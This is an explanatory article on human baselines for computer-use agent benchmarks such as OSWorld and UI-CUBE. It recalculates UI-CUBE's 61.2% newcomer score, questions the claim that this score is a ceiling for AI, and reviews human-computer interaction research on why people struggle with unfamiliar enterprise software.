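# Human baselines for software agents: measuring people on unfamiliar enterprise applications and comparing agents with workers

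## What a human baseline is and what it is used to show

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to an AI system, along with who those people were, what they knew beforehand, what tools they had, and who or what graded their work. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems, often include a human score beside the systems' scores.

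Some of these benchmarks test computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or through the code from which a browser draws the page. Many of the tasks take place in enterprise applications, the software an organisation uses to run its business, such as Salesforce for customer records, SAP for stock, Workday for staff matters and Concur for expenses. Most people use such programs only at work, if at all, so a study participant may never have opened the one used in the test.

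### One run of an agent

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for digital work as having two parts, a model and a harness. The model, a large neural network, makes the decisions. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which shows the model the task and the current screen, carries out the action the model proposes, and returns the result.

For example, an employee has a PDF receipt for a taxi ride on 3 March that cost 42.50 euros and wants the money back. The agent gets a one-sentence instruction to file an expense report for the ride and attach the receipt. The harness takes a screenshot of the expense system's home page and passes it to the model. The model returns one action, such as a click at the pixel position of the "New report" button. The harness performs the click and takes a screenshot of the changed page. One action at a time, the agent opens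 the receipt to find the amount, types it into a field, picks "ground transport" from a menu, uploads the file and presses "Submit". The run stops when the model signals that it has finished or that the task cannot be done, or when it reaches a step limit.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this loop formally in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, which moves the computer from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁. The observation always shows only part of the state. If the employee began a report for March last week and left it as a draft, the home page may not show it, in which case a person looking at the same screen wouldn't know about the draft either.

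Benchmarks differ in what they let the agent see and do. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) includes working imitations of several enterprise applications. The agent can read the page's structure but has to click by giving exact screen coordinates. Step limits also vary widely. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their first experiments, while recent benchmarks with longer tasks allow 500.

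### What a benchmark task consists of

A task has a starting state, an instruction and a checker.

The starting state is the condition of the computer before the first action. For the taxi ride, it would include a signed-in account, an empty list of reports and the receipt in the downloads folder. Xie and colleagues store a snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) and a file of set-up commands, so that every attempt can begin from the same state. They often start with documents already open and windows resized, because people tend to be partway through a task when they want help.

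The checker is the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, usually by inspecting the final state of the application. In UI-CUBE, each task has a test function that reads the application's internal records and returns success or failure with a short message. For the taxi ride, such a function would check for one submitted report containing one expense, dated 3 March, for 42.50 euros, in the right category, with a file attached. A person could upload the receipt before or after typing the amount, but if they pressed "Save" instead of "Submit", the attempt would get the same failing result as an empty form, even if every entry were correct.

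The pass rate is the share of attempts that the checker accepts as fully correct. If twenty people try the taxi task and the checker accepts thirteen of their reports, the pass rate is 65%. On long tasks, a pass rate doesn't show how much of the work was completed in failed attempts, so some benchmarks also report a partial score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, includes a task similar to the taxi one but much harder. The agent has to file a reimbursement claim in an old portal by following a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. The benchmark's tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, explains that full completion requires every checkpoint to pass, while the partial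 score is the average fraction satisfied. An attempt that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints therefore gets a partial score of 96% but counts as a failure in the pass rate.

Checkers also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 agent runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected an acceptable result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark built on the enterprise platform ServiceNow. All 150 runs came from agents, but a person whose work goes through the same checker faces the same risk, so some of the seven failures in the taxi example might be checker errors.

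### Three uses of a human score

The most modest use of a human score is to show that the tasks can be done. Benchmark builders need this because a task with a missing file or a contradictory instruction would count against every agent. For OSWorld 2.0, two independent annotators completed each task from beginning to end, and the team revised or removed tasks that turned out to be infeasible or ambiguous. Xie and colleagues had earlier done much the same, with each task attempted by two authors who had not written it. One success per task is enough for this purpose, and it hardly matters how long it takes or who achieves it, so the person could even be the programmer who built a benchmark's imitation expense system.

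An average pass rate is a poor way to show that tasks are feasible. A pass rate of 65% over twenty tasks could mean that about two thirds of the participants solved each task, so every task is possible. It could also mean that everyone solved thirteen tasks and nobody solved the other seven, which may be broken. Only the results for each task can show which of these happened.

A second use is to set a level that agents approach or pass. In 2024 the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, against 72.36% for people, and for some time the gap served as a measure of how far the technology had to go. Agents have since closed that gap. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed Claude Fable 5.1 in November 2026 with a partial score of 77.9%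 and full completion of 41.7%, on a run with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a partial score of 72.6% at a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours.

The significance of an AI system passing a human level depends on which people set that level. The OSWorld human baseline comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, defines its reference group as a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. Either group can define a human level, but "above the human level on OSWorld" means above the level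 of computer science students using these programs for the first time.

The third use matters to an employer. A firm that is considering giving its expense claims to an agent wants the human score to represent the worker who files them now. In an invented example, six of ten newcomers complete the taxi task and an agent passes 80% of the time, so the agent looks 20 points better than a human. But the office assistant who handles the firm's claims files forty reports a week and gets 98% of them right. The same agent does worse than this assistant. Over a thousand reports, it would leave 200 for someone to find and repair, compared with the assistant's 20.

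So a figure can be sound for the first use and misleading for the third. A claim about replacing workers depends almost entirely on who took the test, whereas a claim about feasibility does not, because the six newcomers who succeeded show that the task can be done even though four others failed. Cristescu and colleagues report that people with no experience of their applications passed 61.2% of the complex tasks. That result is informative about first encounters with such software, but it does not show how someone who uses Concur every week would have done.

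The worker probably scores higher in most cases, but not always. An assistant used to one firm's version of the system might enter the taxi ride under a project code, as that firm requires, and fail a checker that expects the field to be empty. The size of the gap is also unknown until somebody measures it, so simply adding a margin is not a reliable way to estimate the worker's score.

Readers can at least judge what a baseline figure can be used to show if the report describes the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI test. Developers who call a baseline "expert" must also name the specific field of expertise. None of these requirements is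 specific to chemistry or biology.

### What people already know when they sit down

"Experience" is too loose a word for describing participants, because it covers at least three things that can come apart.

Application familiarity is knowing where things are in a program and how it behaves. A help-desk technician who unlocks accounts and changes permissions in the expense system all day has this familiarity, but may never have filed a claim and may not know whether the firm treats a taxi to the airport as travel or as a local expense.

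Task familiarity is having done the same task before, in any program. For example, a former intern may have entered taxi receipts every week in another company's system by copying each figure into the box named on a checklist. The intern knows roughly what to expect (an amount, a date, a category, an attachment and a final confirmation) but has never seen this program and never learned what the categories were for.

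Domain knowledge means knowing the business rules and vocabulary behind the task. A tax law lecturer whose secretary has always filed their expense claims can explain which expenses an employer may reimburse and what a valid receipt has to show, but has never done the task or opened the software.

All three people could truthfully tick a box marked "some relevant experience", but they would get stuck in different places. The technician would hesitate over the category and the lecturer over the upload button. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish between interface fluency and professional competence in agents. Evidence that an agent can use the right controls in a dense professional program does not show that it can complete a piece of professional work.

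### Newcomer, trained and experienced-worker baselines

A newcomer baseline comes from people who have never used the application. The OSWorld and UI-CUBE figures are both of this kind. The label refers only to familiarity with the application, so a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience who has never opened Concur is as much a newcomer to it as a computer science student. Two newcomer baselines on the same tasks could therefore differ widely, depending on how much domain knowledge the participants had.

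A trained baseline comes from people who received a stated amount of training in the application before the test. Cristescu and colleagues cite one from WorkArena++, a set of 682 workflow tasks on ServiceNow, where people reached 93.9% after what they call "minimal training". The UI-CUBE newcomers scored far lower, but the tasks and software were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the training. "Minimal" also doesn't specify the amount of training, as the definition requires, and training could mean a ten-minute video or a two-day course. If the practice exercises resemble the test tasks, participants become familiar with the tasks as well as the program.

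An experienced-worker baseline comes from people who do this work in this application as part of their job. They would normally have all three kinds of familiarity, and of these baselines, only this one directly measures the people an agent might replace. Describing participants as "skilled" does not show that they are experienced workers. OSWorld 2.0 gives times for a skilled human user, which could mean either a trained participant or someone who does the job. The annotators who produced about 90% of its tasks had learned the professional software from video tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments.

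## Reading a published baseline: how newcomers scored 61% in UI-CUBE

UI-CUBE's 61.2% is a baseline for newcomers using enterprise software. Cristescu and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025 and published human results for each group of tasks, so readers can check which conclusions the overall score supports. All six authors work for UiPath, which sells office automation software.

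### The tasks and how the checker marks them

UI-CUBE has 136 simple tasks and 90 complex ones. A simple task tests the use of one control on a web page, such as a date picker or a drop-down list. UI-CUBE uses up to twenty purpose-built variants of each control instead of tasks collected from real work. For example, some date pickers require a range of days, and others block certain dates under a business rule.

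Fifty of the complex tasks use pages built for the benchmark that don't imitate any named product. UiPath's web page about the benchmark lists 40 of these as copy-paste tasks, such as compiling quarterly sales figures or collecting PDFs from a tree of folders, and 10 as business-process tasks, such as merging duplicate customers or converting amounts to one currency. The other 40 complex tasks are split evenly among five imitation applications: Salesforce, SAP's stock overview, Workday, Concur and a Kanban board, where people plan projects by moving cards for pieces of work between columns such as "to do" and "done".

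Each imitation has 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code and reproduces only selected workflows, so "Salesforce" in the results means a small model of Salesforce. Someone who uses the real product every day would recognise most of it but might not find a familiar shortcut.

Some tasks end with a change in the application. For a time-off request in Workday, for example, the checker compares the submitted dates with the expected ones. Many complex tasks end with the participant submitting an answer as JSON, a text format that labels each item of data in quotation marks and uses braces, colons and commas for structure. The checker rejects malformed JSON before checking its content. But it can ignore differences in capitalization, stray spaces and the order of a list, and some classification tasks allow one error.

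### How people did

UiPath asked people with no experience of the applications to do the tasks by hand, following written instructions. They passed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. The table uses Cristescu and colleagues' grouping, which puts the Kanban board among the simple collections.

| Grouped as | Collection | Tasks in benchmark | Pass rate | Mean time (seconds) | Mean steps |
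|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Combo boxes | 20 | 100% | 11.0 | 4.05 |
| Simple | Date pickers | 20 | 100% | 15.3 | 7.15 |
| Simple | Time pickers | 20 | 100% | 9.5 | 6.00 |
| Simple | Input forms | 20 | 90% | 20.6 | 11.30 |
| Simple | Lists and tables | 20 | 95% | 6.8 | 4.25 |
| Simple | Menus and trees | 20 | 100% | 2.9 | 2.05 |
| Simple | Search and interaction | 16 | 100% | 8.7 | 4.25 |
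| Simple | Kanban board | 8 | 100% | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| Complex | Business process | 10 | 50% | 267.2 | 75.40 |
| Complex | Copy-paste | 40 | 53.3% | 177.7 | 72.87 |
| Complex | Salesforce | 8 | 62.5% | 122.5 | 55.50 |
| Complex | Concur | 8 | 50% | 130.4 | 34.12 |
| Complex | SAP stock | 8 | 50% | 183.3 | 33.62 |
| Complex | Workday | 8 | 62.5% | 42.8 | 14.25 |

The tasks UI-CUBE calls "complex" are short compared with those in OSWorld 2.0. Even the business-process tasks took people less than five minutes on average, while a skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours on OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

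UI-CUBE gives four explanations for the low scores on complex tasks. The instructions were long and full of business rules, so people had to read them closely. People had to write JSON by hand, where syntax errors are easy to make. The tasks involved long sequences, which the paper puts at "150+ steps", and one mistake spoiled the whole attempt. The participants had never used systems like Salesforce, SAP or Workday and had to learn them during the test.

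### How the agents did

UI-CUBE tested five agents: Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 4.0, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, and three versions of UiPath's own Screen Agent. Screen Agent uses a general model from Google or OpenAI to plan each action and a separate component to find the right point on the screen. Every agent attempted the tasks at three screen resolutions.

| Agent | Simple, mean of three resolutions | Complex, mean of three resolutions | Complex, full HD only |
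|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 10.5% | 16.4% |
| Screen Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| Screen Agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% | 26.9% |
| Screen Agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% | 28.4% |

The averages include 4K, the highest resolution, where the best agent's score on complex tasks dropped to 11.9%. UI-CUBE does not state which resolution the people used. If they used ordinary full HD screens, their 61.2% is more comparable to 28.4% than to 19.4%.

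The step limit may also have lowered the agents' scores. According to UiPath's web page, agents could take at most 50 steps per attempt, while people averaged more than 70 on the copy-paste and business-process tasks and 55.5 in Salesforce. If UiPath counted steps the same way for both, an agent that needed as many steps as the average participant would have run out in all three collections.

It is unclear whether the same limit applied to the scores in the paper. UI-CUBE reports that Claude needed 2.1 times as many steps as people on complex tasks, which would be about 87 steps given the human average of 41.4. The ratio may have been calculated task by task, or the runs may have differed. The web page also lists slightly different scores for complex tasks, from 8.71% to 17.41%.

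UiPath has a commercial interest in these results. Its annual report lists about 10,747 customers in January 2026 for a platform that combines software robots, AI agents and people. Its own agent got the highest scores in its benchmark. UI-CUBE also recommends breaking complex work into simpler steps that agents can handle, and UiPath sells software to coordinate such steps. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company has published the benchmark's code, so others can rerun it.

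The agent scores are now old. In UiPath's blog post *Technical Tuesday*, Screen Agent reaches 67.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, using Claude Opus 4.5. The post mentions continuing tests on UI-CUBE but gives no scores, and no later UI-CUBE scores appear to be public. UiPath added newer models, including GPT-5.5, according to its *June 2026* (2026) release notes. Agents have improved so much on OSWorld since 2025 that current ones would probably score higher than 9–19% on UI-CUBE, but nobody can say how much higher without running the benchmark.

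### Where the 61.2% comes from

The published pass rate for the 90 complex tasks does not seem to come from the obvious calculation, passes divided by attempts.

The six collections that the table groups as complex have a plain average of 54.7%:

(50.0 + 53.3 + 62.5 + 50.0 + 50.0 + 62.5) / 6 = 54.7

Adding the Kanban board's 100% and dividing by seven gives 61.2%. UI-CUBE counts the Kanban tasks among the 90 complex ones when describing the benchmark, although its results table puts them under simple tasks.

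Two other published figures fit this reading. The human average of 41.4 steps on complex tasks is also the plain average of the seven collections. The 97.9% figure is the plain average of the simple collections without the Kanban board, whereas pooling their 136 tasks would give 97.8%. The average time does not fit, because UI-CUBE reports 149.2 seconds, but the plain average is 133.8 seconds with the Kanban board and 154.0 without it.

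A plain average of the collections' scores gives the eight Kanban tasks, which took people about twelve seconds each, as much weight as forty copy-paste tasks. Weighting each collection by its listed number of tasks lowers the human score to about 58%, or about 54% without the Kanban tasks.

UiPath may also have tested both people and agents on 67 complex tasks rather than 90. The agents' complex scores at each resolution do not match whole numbers of tasks out of 90. For instance, 28.4% would be 25.6 tasks out of 90, but it is 19 out of 67. All fifteen of the agents' scores match a whole number out of 67 to within rounding, and so does the human score, since 41 out of 67 is 61.2%.

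The step averages make this less likely for the people. In each of the five applications, the average is a whole number of steps divided by eight (Workday's 14.25 is 114 divided by 8), and the averages for the groups of twenty simple tasks are all multiples of one twentieth. One recorded attempt per task would produce this pattern. If so, people passed 26 of the 40 application tasks and 5 of the 10 business-process tasks. Their 53.3% on copy-paste tasks cannot come from single attempts at 40 tasks, but it fits 8 out of 15 or 16 out of 30. The overall pass rate would then be 39 out of 65 (60%) or 47 out of 80 (just under 59%).

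These are a reader's calculations, which the paper neither confirms nor explains. The human figure is more likely to be the average of seven collections, because that would also account for the number of steps. If so, counting or leaving out one easy collection changes the human score by more than six points, and the people and the agents may have attempted different sets of tasks, which would weaken any comparison between them.

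### What the paper leaves out about the people

Cristescu and colleagues say almost nothing about the participants except that they lacked experience with the applications. UI-CUBE doesn't report how many people took part, how UiPath recruited them, how much they were paid, how many attempts each task received or whether there was a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for biological and chemical evaluations, asks developers for the time allowed, the resources available to participants and the average time they spent. Of these three, UI-CUBE reports only the average time.

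These gaps affect what the scores mean. The published table would look the same whether one person did all eight Workday tasks or eight people did one each. If one person did them all, the 62.5% might mostly reflect that person's habits, and they would have known the application better by the eighth task than at the first. If eight people did one each, every attempt was someone's first use of the application.

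Recruitment matters because participants had to write JSON, which a software developer does easily but a payroll clerk may never have seen. Time limits and pay affect how long people persist. SAP tasks took about three minutes on average, but without knowing the rules, a reader can't tell whether the people who failed submitted a wrong answer, ran out of time or gave up.

### Whether unfamiliar software caused the failures

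In its conclusion, UI-CUBE connects the 61.2% with people "encountering unfamiliar applications". People passed 50% to 62.5% of the tasks in the imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Concur, 53.3% of the copy-paste tasks and 50% of the business-process tasks. They therefore did no worse in the four imitations than on the copy-paste and business-process pages, which imitate no product, as they should have if unfamiliar products caused most of the failures. This is only a rough test. Each application had eight tasks, so the difference between 50% and 62.5% is a single task, and the six scores are too close to rank.

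Unfamiliarity may still have lowered the score here, because the participants had never seen the copy-paste pages either. Those tasks also took more steps, which gave people more chances to make mistakes. The extra steps could have caused about as many failures as the unfamiliar products did elsewhere.

A small calculation shows how much damage length can do under all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a person gets 99.2% of steps right, mistakes are independent, and nobody notices and corrects them. The chance of finishing a 75-step task without a mistake is 0.992⁷⁵, or about 55%. That is close to the scores on copy-paste and business-process tasks, so an error rate below 1% per step could explain them without any special difficulty in learning the software. (The authors' "150+ steps" overstates the typical length, since no collection averaged more than 75.4, but 75 is enough.)

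The same arithmetic weakens one of UI-CUBE's conclusions about the agents. They achieved 68–87% of the human pass rate on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. UI-CUBE argues that these proportions would have stayed steady if agents and people differed only in degree, so the drop must come from fundamental limits in memory, planning and coordination. But the proportion can fall even when an agent is equally reliable at every step of both kinds of task. An agent that gets 97% of steps right would pass a five-step task 86% of the time, against 96% for the person, which is about nine tenths of the human rate. It would pass a 75-step task 10% of the time, less than a fifth of the human rate. The agents may still have the limits UI-CUBE describes, but the falling proportion isn't evidence for them.

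Task length explains the results on enterprise applications less well. At a 99.2% success rate per step, people should have passed about 89% of the 14-step Workday tasks, but they passed 62.5%. They passed half of the SAP and Concur tasks, where the expected rate was about 76%. Something besides length seems to have hurt them, and not knowing where things were is a plausible cause. In SAP, people also spent about 5.5 seconds on each step, longer than in any other collection and more than twice as long as on copy-paste tasks. They may have been searching an unfamiliar screen, or simply reading dense stock tables. The evidence is thin, because two more passes in each of SAP and Concur would have brought both to 75%, close to the expected rate.

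The Kanban board was just as new to the participants, yet they passed all eight of its tasks, averaging under four steps per task. Being new to an application evidently hurts performance little when the task is short and the page is easy to read.

Handwritten JSON is a more awkward rival explanation for the 61% score, because it has little to do with office work. Someone could find all twelve names and telephone numbers in a scattered table and copy them correctly, but if they left out one comma, the checker would reject the answer just as if they had found nothing. In a real job they would have typed the numbers into a form or a spreadsheet. UI-CUBE names JSON as a cause but does not report how many attempts failed because of it, which could have been counted from the rejected submissions.

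Some rejected answers may also have been right. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the rate of this error varied widely between benchmarks. WebArena, which tests web tasks and relies partly on matching answers, rejected acceptable results in 5 of 23 recorded failures. OSWorld, which inspects the final state of the computer, did so in 8 of 57. AssistantBench, which only matches answers to questions about the open web, did so in none of 23. Knowing how UI-CUBE checks results therefore reveals little about how often it rejects acceptable ones, and the audit did not cover UI-CUBE.

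UiPath could have separated these causes by giving the same tasks to people trained in the applications, or by letting newcomers enter their answers in a form instead of JSON. It reports neither test, and the trained baseline from *WorkArena++* (2024) can't replace either one because it comes from different tasks.

### The claim that 61.2% is a ceiling for AI

Cristescu and colleagues conclude that 61.2% "represents a realistic ceiling for current AI systems operating in enterprise environments", particularly in unfamiliar applications. They do not spell out how they get from the human result to this conclusion. The argument appears to need four premises:

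1. People new to the applications passed 61.2% of the complex tasks.
2. Agents are in the same position as those people, because they also lack experience of the applications.
3. Whatever made the people fail will make agents fail at least as often.
4. The average score of people in that position is the most that an agent in it can reach.

The figure in the first premise is shaky, as the recalculation shows, but the argument would have the same form with 55% or 58%.

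The claim that agents are in the same position as newcomers is partly true. UI-CUBE reports that agents often chose the wrong icon or menu item because they did not know the application. But unlike a person who has never opened Salesforce or SAP, an agent may have learned about them from text in its training data.

The claim about shared causes of failure is weaker. Language models write JSON routinely, so an agent could pass every task that people failed because of a missing comma. Agents also don't get bored halfway through a table of invoices. But they make mistakes that people rarely make, such as clicking the right day in the wrong month or just missing a button. If people and agents fail for different reasons, they will often fail on different tasks, and the human failures then don't limit how well agents can score.

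The argument's last premise is wrong because an average is not a maximum, even for the group that produced it. Unless all the participants did equally well, some scored above the average. If each task had a single attempt, as the step averages suggest, a different newcomer might have passed many of the tasks that the first failed. Agents also don't stop at the newcomers' level in practice, since the score that Dong reports for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld is already well above the newcomers' score there.

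A more modest claim holds up, which is that 61.2% was a sensible target for the next few versions of the agents. The best agent in the study averaged 19.4% on complex tasks, so matching newcomers would have been a large improvement. It may also have been reasonable to guess that agents would not pass that level soon, but that guess would depend on how fast agents were improving, which a human test does not measure.

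The 61.2% figure is not evidence of a limit on trained workers, because none of the premises concerns people who know the application. A firm that reads it as the best anyone can do with such software might accept an agent that fails almost four tasks in ten, believing that its own staff do no better. Newcomers failed three times out of eight on Workday tasks such as requesting time off and updating contact details, a failure rate that an employer would not accept from an HR assistant.

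## Why people fail in software they do not know

Cristescu and colleagues give unfamiliar applications as one of four explanations for the newcomers' failures, but they do not explain how unfamiliarity makes someone fail. Research on human-computer interaction explains much of this. Much of that research dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when many office workers were using menus and windows for the first time. Screens look different now, but most of the difficulties it describes concern what a person knows about a program, so they probably still apply.

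### From a goal to a control

People start with a goal in their own terms, such as getting 42.50 euros back for a taxi, but a program offers menus, fields and buttons. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, calls the distance between the goal and the controls the gulf of execution. To cross it, a person has to form an intention, work out which actions would achieve it, and carry them out. The person then has to cross the gulf of evaluation by seeing what changed, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. For example, an employee who presses "Save" may find the expense report listed as "Open" and have to decide whether that means the firm has received it.

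Each of the two controls on Norman's own refrigerator affected both compartments, although their labels, "freezer" and "fresh food", suggested that each set the temperature of only one. Norman suspected that one control adjusted the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air from a single cooling mechanism between the compartments. The instructions also told owners to wait 24 hours after any change, by which time they could easily forget what they had changed. Norman thought a short description of the mechanism would have made the controls usable by giving owners a conceptual model, an idea of how the parts work together.

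A newcomer to an expense system can lack a mental model of how it works even if every label is clear. Someone who doesn't know that one report can hold many expenses may create a new report for each receipt. They will fill in every field correctly and still fail a checker that requires a single report.

### Words and labels

Users and designers often use different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. The researchers estimate that a program that recognises only its designer's preferred word will fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations.

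Those figures apply to people who must think of the word themselves, for example in a search box. A menu is easier, because an employee looking for "reimbursement" may recognise "expense report" as close enough. Franzke (1995), in *Turning Research into Practice*, measured how long this kind of recognition takes. The 76 participants knew Macintosh computers but had never used a graphing program. Each used one of four interfaces to make a line graph and then change its legend, fonts and titles.

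When a control's label clearly matched the wording of the task, participants found it in about ten to twenty seconds, however many other objects were on the screen. When the match was poor, they took up to 90 seconds, or up to two minutes if the screen was also crowded. The experimenter gave a hint after two minutes without progress, so some searches might have lasted longer without the hint. Participants tended to try unlabeled controls last.

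Poor labels seem to matter less once people have had time to learn them. *Natural command names and initial learning* reports an experiment in which typists who had never used a computer spent two hours learning simple text editors. They performed about as well whether or not the commands used the words that typists most often chose. But someone who first meets a label during a scored attempt has not had that time to learn it.

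### Exploring without help

Franzke's experiment tested a theory by Peter Polson and Clayton Lewis of how people learn a program by exploring it. According to the theory, people form a goal, look for a label that seems likely to move them toward it, act on that label, and check whether the result brought them closer. Exploration can fail because the person forms an unsuitable goal, can't find the right control, doesn't know how to operate it, or misreads the program's response.

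People find it especially hard to notice that they are pursuing an unsuitable goal. Rieman (1996), in *A Field Study of Exploratory Learning Strategies*, describes an earlier laboratory trial in which people had to make a graph from a spreadsheet. A few did not realise that the program could plot the data itself, so they ignored the graph menus and looked for drawing tools. Better labels would not have helped them much, since they were searching for something else, but brief help from another user might have.

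People can usually get help with software at work. Rieman asked 14 computer users to keep diaries for a working week, and they recorded 60 occasions on which they learned, or tried to learn, something about their computers. They tried things out on 37 of these occasions. On nine of the 37 they used no other method, and on the rest they combined it with others, most often reading a manual. A benchmark participant with no manual and nobody to ask is therefore exploring in a way that these people seldom did.

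Franzke's participants needed about six hints each to finish the first graph. Four of the 76 did not finish even with hints, and many more would presumably have failed without them. On a second, similar graph, they needed about one hint and took half as long, and waiting a week between the two graphs made only a small difference. Much of the newcomers' difficulty was in finding each action for the first time.

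### Habits from other programs

People also bring expectations from programs they already know. Franzke's participants had all used Microsoft Word, where most commands were in menus. They tried menus and labelled buttons first, and were slow to discover that they could double-click on part of a graph or drag it. The habit only slowed them down, but habits like this can also cause errors that nobody notices. For example, someone whose old program saved entries automatically may close a form in a new program that discards them.

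Hospitals that replace their electronic record system offer a larger, messier test, because their staff know the work but are used to the old system. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review, describes a large academic health system where reports of medication safety problems in children rose fivefold but were back at their earlier level three months later. But an analysis of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, found no link between changing systems and harm to patients.

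Old habits may explain part of the fivefold rise, but the reports can't separate their effect from other causes. Staff may report more problems when they know a system is new, and the new system may have had faults that the hospital later fixed.

### What enterprise software adds

Many departments share an enterprise application, each firm sets it up differently, and its records have to satisfy accountants and auditors. These conditions create obstacles that people rarely meet in a word processor.

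One reason people fail is that the software does not show them a prerequisite. For example, an employee may be unable to submit an expense report until someone in another department has assigned them a cost centre, the account that the expense is charged to. The employee has found the "Submit" button and knows how to use it, but it may be greyed out with nothing on the page to explain what is missing.

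Other form fields depend on company rules, such as whether a taxi ride needs a project code. Participants cannot discover these rules by exploring the software. Workers know them because a colleague explained them, so a fair test has to state them in the instruction or give participants somewhere to look them up.

Crowded business screens often use small, unlabeled icons for frequent actions. A tick might check the entries for mistakes, while a disk icon submits them permanently. Franzke's results suggest that newcomers will try such icons after they have gone through the menus.

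While one person edits a product's details, the program may also lock the record so that nobody else can change it and the two don't overwrite each other's work. A newcomer who sees the resulting message can easily think it means their own entries are wrong and start changing correct ones.

Some actions can't be undone. Once a clerk has posted a payment or a movement of stock, the program may keep the entry permanently and allow only a second entry that cancels it. This is particularly awkward for newcomers, who learn mainly by exploring and can spoil the task with one click. Rieman cites earlier research in which novices exploring a completely new system often made major errors they could not recover from, even with basic manuals and tutorials.

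### A stock transfer by a newcomer and a clerk

Suppose a participant receives this instruction: "Transfer 40 cases of hand soap from the Lyon plant to the Lille plant. The lorry leaves today and arrives tomorrow." A plant here is any site where the firm keeps stock, and a case holds 12 bottles. Real stock systems present similar choices.

| Step | Newcomer | Experienced clerk | What the newcomer lacks |
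|---|---|---|---|
| Find the screen | Opens "Stock overview", which only displays stock, then tries four other menu entries | Opens "Goods movement" | Application familiarity |
| Choose the type of movement | Picks the first code in the list, which moves stock immediately | Picks the code that shows stock as "in transit" until Lille confirms delivery | Domain knowledge |
| Enter the quantity | Types 40 and leaves the unit as bottles | Changes the unit to cases, then types 40 | Task familiarity |
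| Choose a storage area in Lille | Accepts the area already filled in | Picks area 2, where the firm keeps liquids | Domain knowledge |
| Respond to "Record locked" | Suspects a wrong entry and changes the date | Waits for a colleague to close the soap's record, then tries again | Application familiarity |
| Post the transfer | Clicks the tick, which only checks the entries | Clicks the disk and notes the document number | Application familiarity |
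| Check the result | Sees no error message and stops | Looks in "Stock overview" for 480 bottles in transit | Task familiarity |

The newcomer transferred nothing because they never posted the entry. Even if they had found the disk icon and posted it, the program would have recorded 40 bottles instead of 480, shown them in Lille while they were still on the road, and put them in the wrong storage area. The newcomer would then have needed to post a cancelling entry on a screen they had also never seen.

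A warehouse manager from another firm would do better, even if they had never opened this program. They would look for a way to record goods in transit and check whether the quantity was in bottles or cases, but they might still struggle with the menu, the lock and the icons. A ten-minute demonstration could solve those problems, but even an expert in the software could not guess the rule about liquids.

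### How hospital staff learned new systems

Studies of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which firms use for stock, purchasing and accounts, seem to describe difficulties more often than they count failures. For example, in *Improving ERP system usability for novice and expert users*, Kallio (2021) asked new and long-time users of a system for ferry operators about their experiences and had them perform tasks, to guide a redesign. Research on health-record systems offers more figures.

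Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage (2010), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Health Care*, tested the same seven nurses twice on a patient-record system at a Danish hospital. The nurses had 2 to 31 years of nursing experience. Before the first test, they had 14 to 30 hours of training in the system, which they were just starting to use on their wards. On average, they solved 3.57 of seven tasks that resembled their daily work, such as planning patients' care from information in the records.

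Fifteen months later, after using the system for about two hours a day, the nurses solved an average of 6.29 tasks, or 90%, up from about half on the first test. They already knew nursing before that test, so most of the gain probably came from learning the program and how to do their usual work in it. They had seen the test tasks before, but it seems unlikely that they remembered much after 15 months. Their first result is a trained baseline, and it was low even though they had far more preparation than a benchmark participant is likely to get.

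The nurses had not become significantly faster. They still ran into many of the same difficulties, though these were less severe. Of the 103 usability problems Kjeldskov and colleagues identified, 43 appeared in both tests. Another 20 appeared only in the later test, mainly because the nurses were now using functions they had not known about at first.

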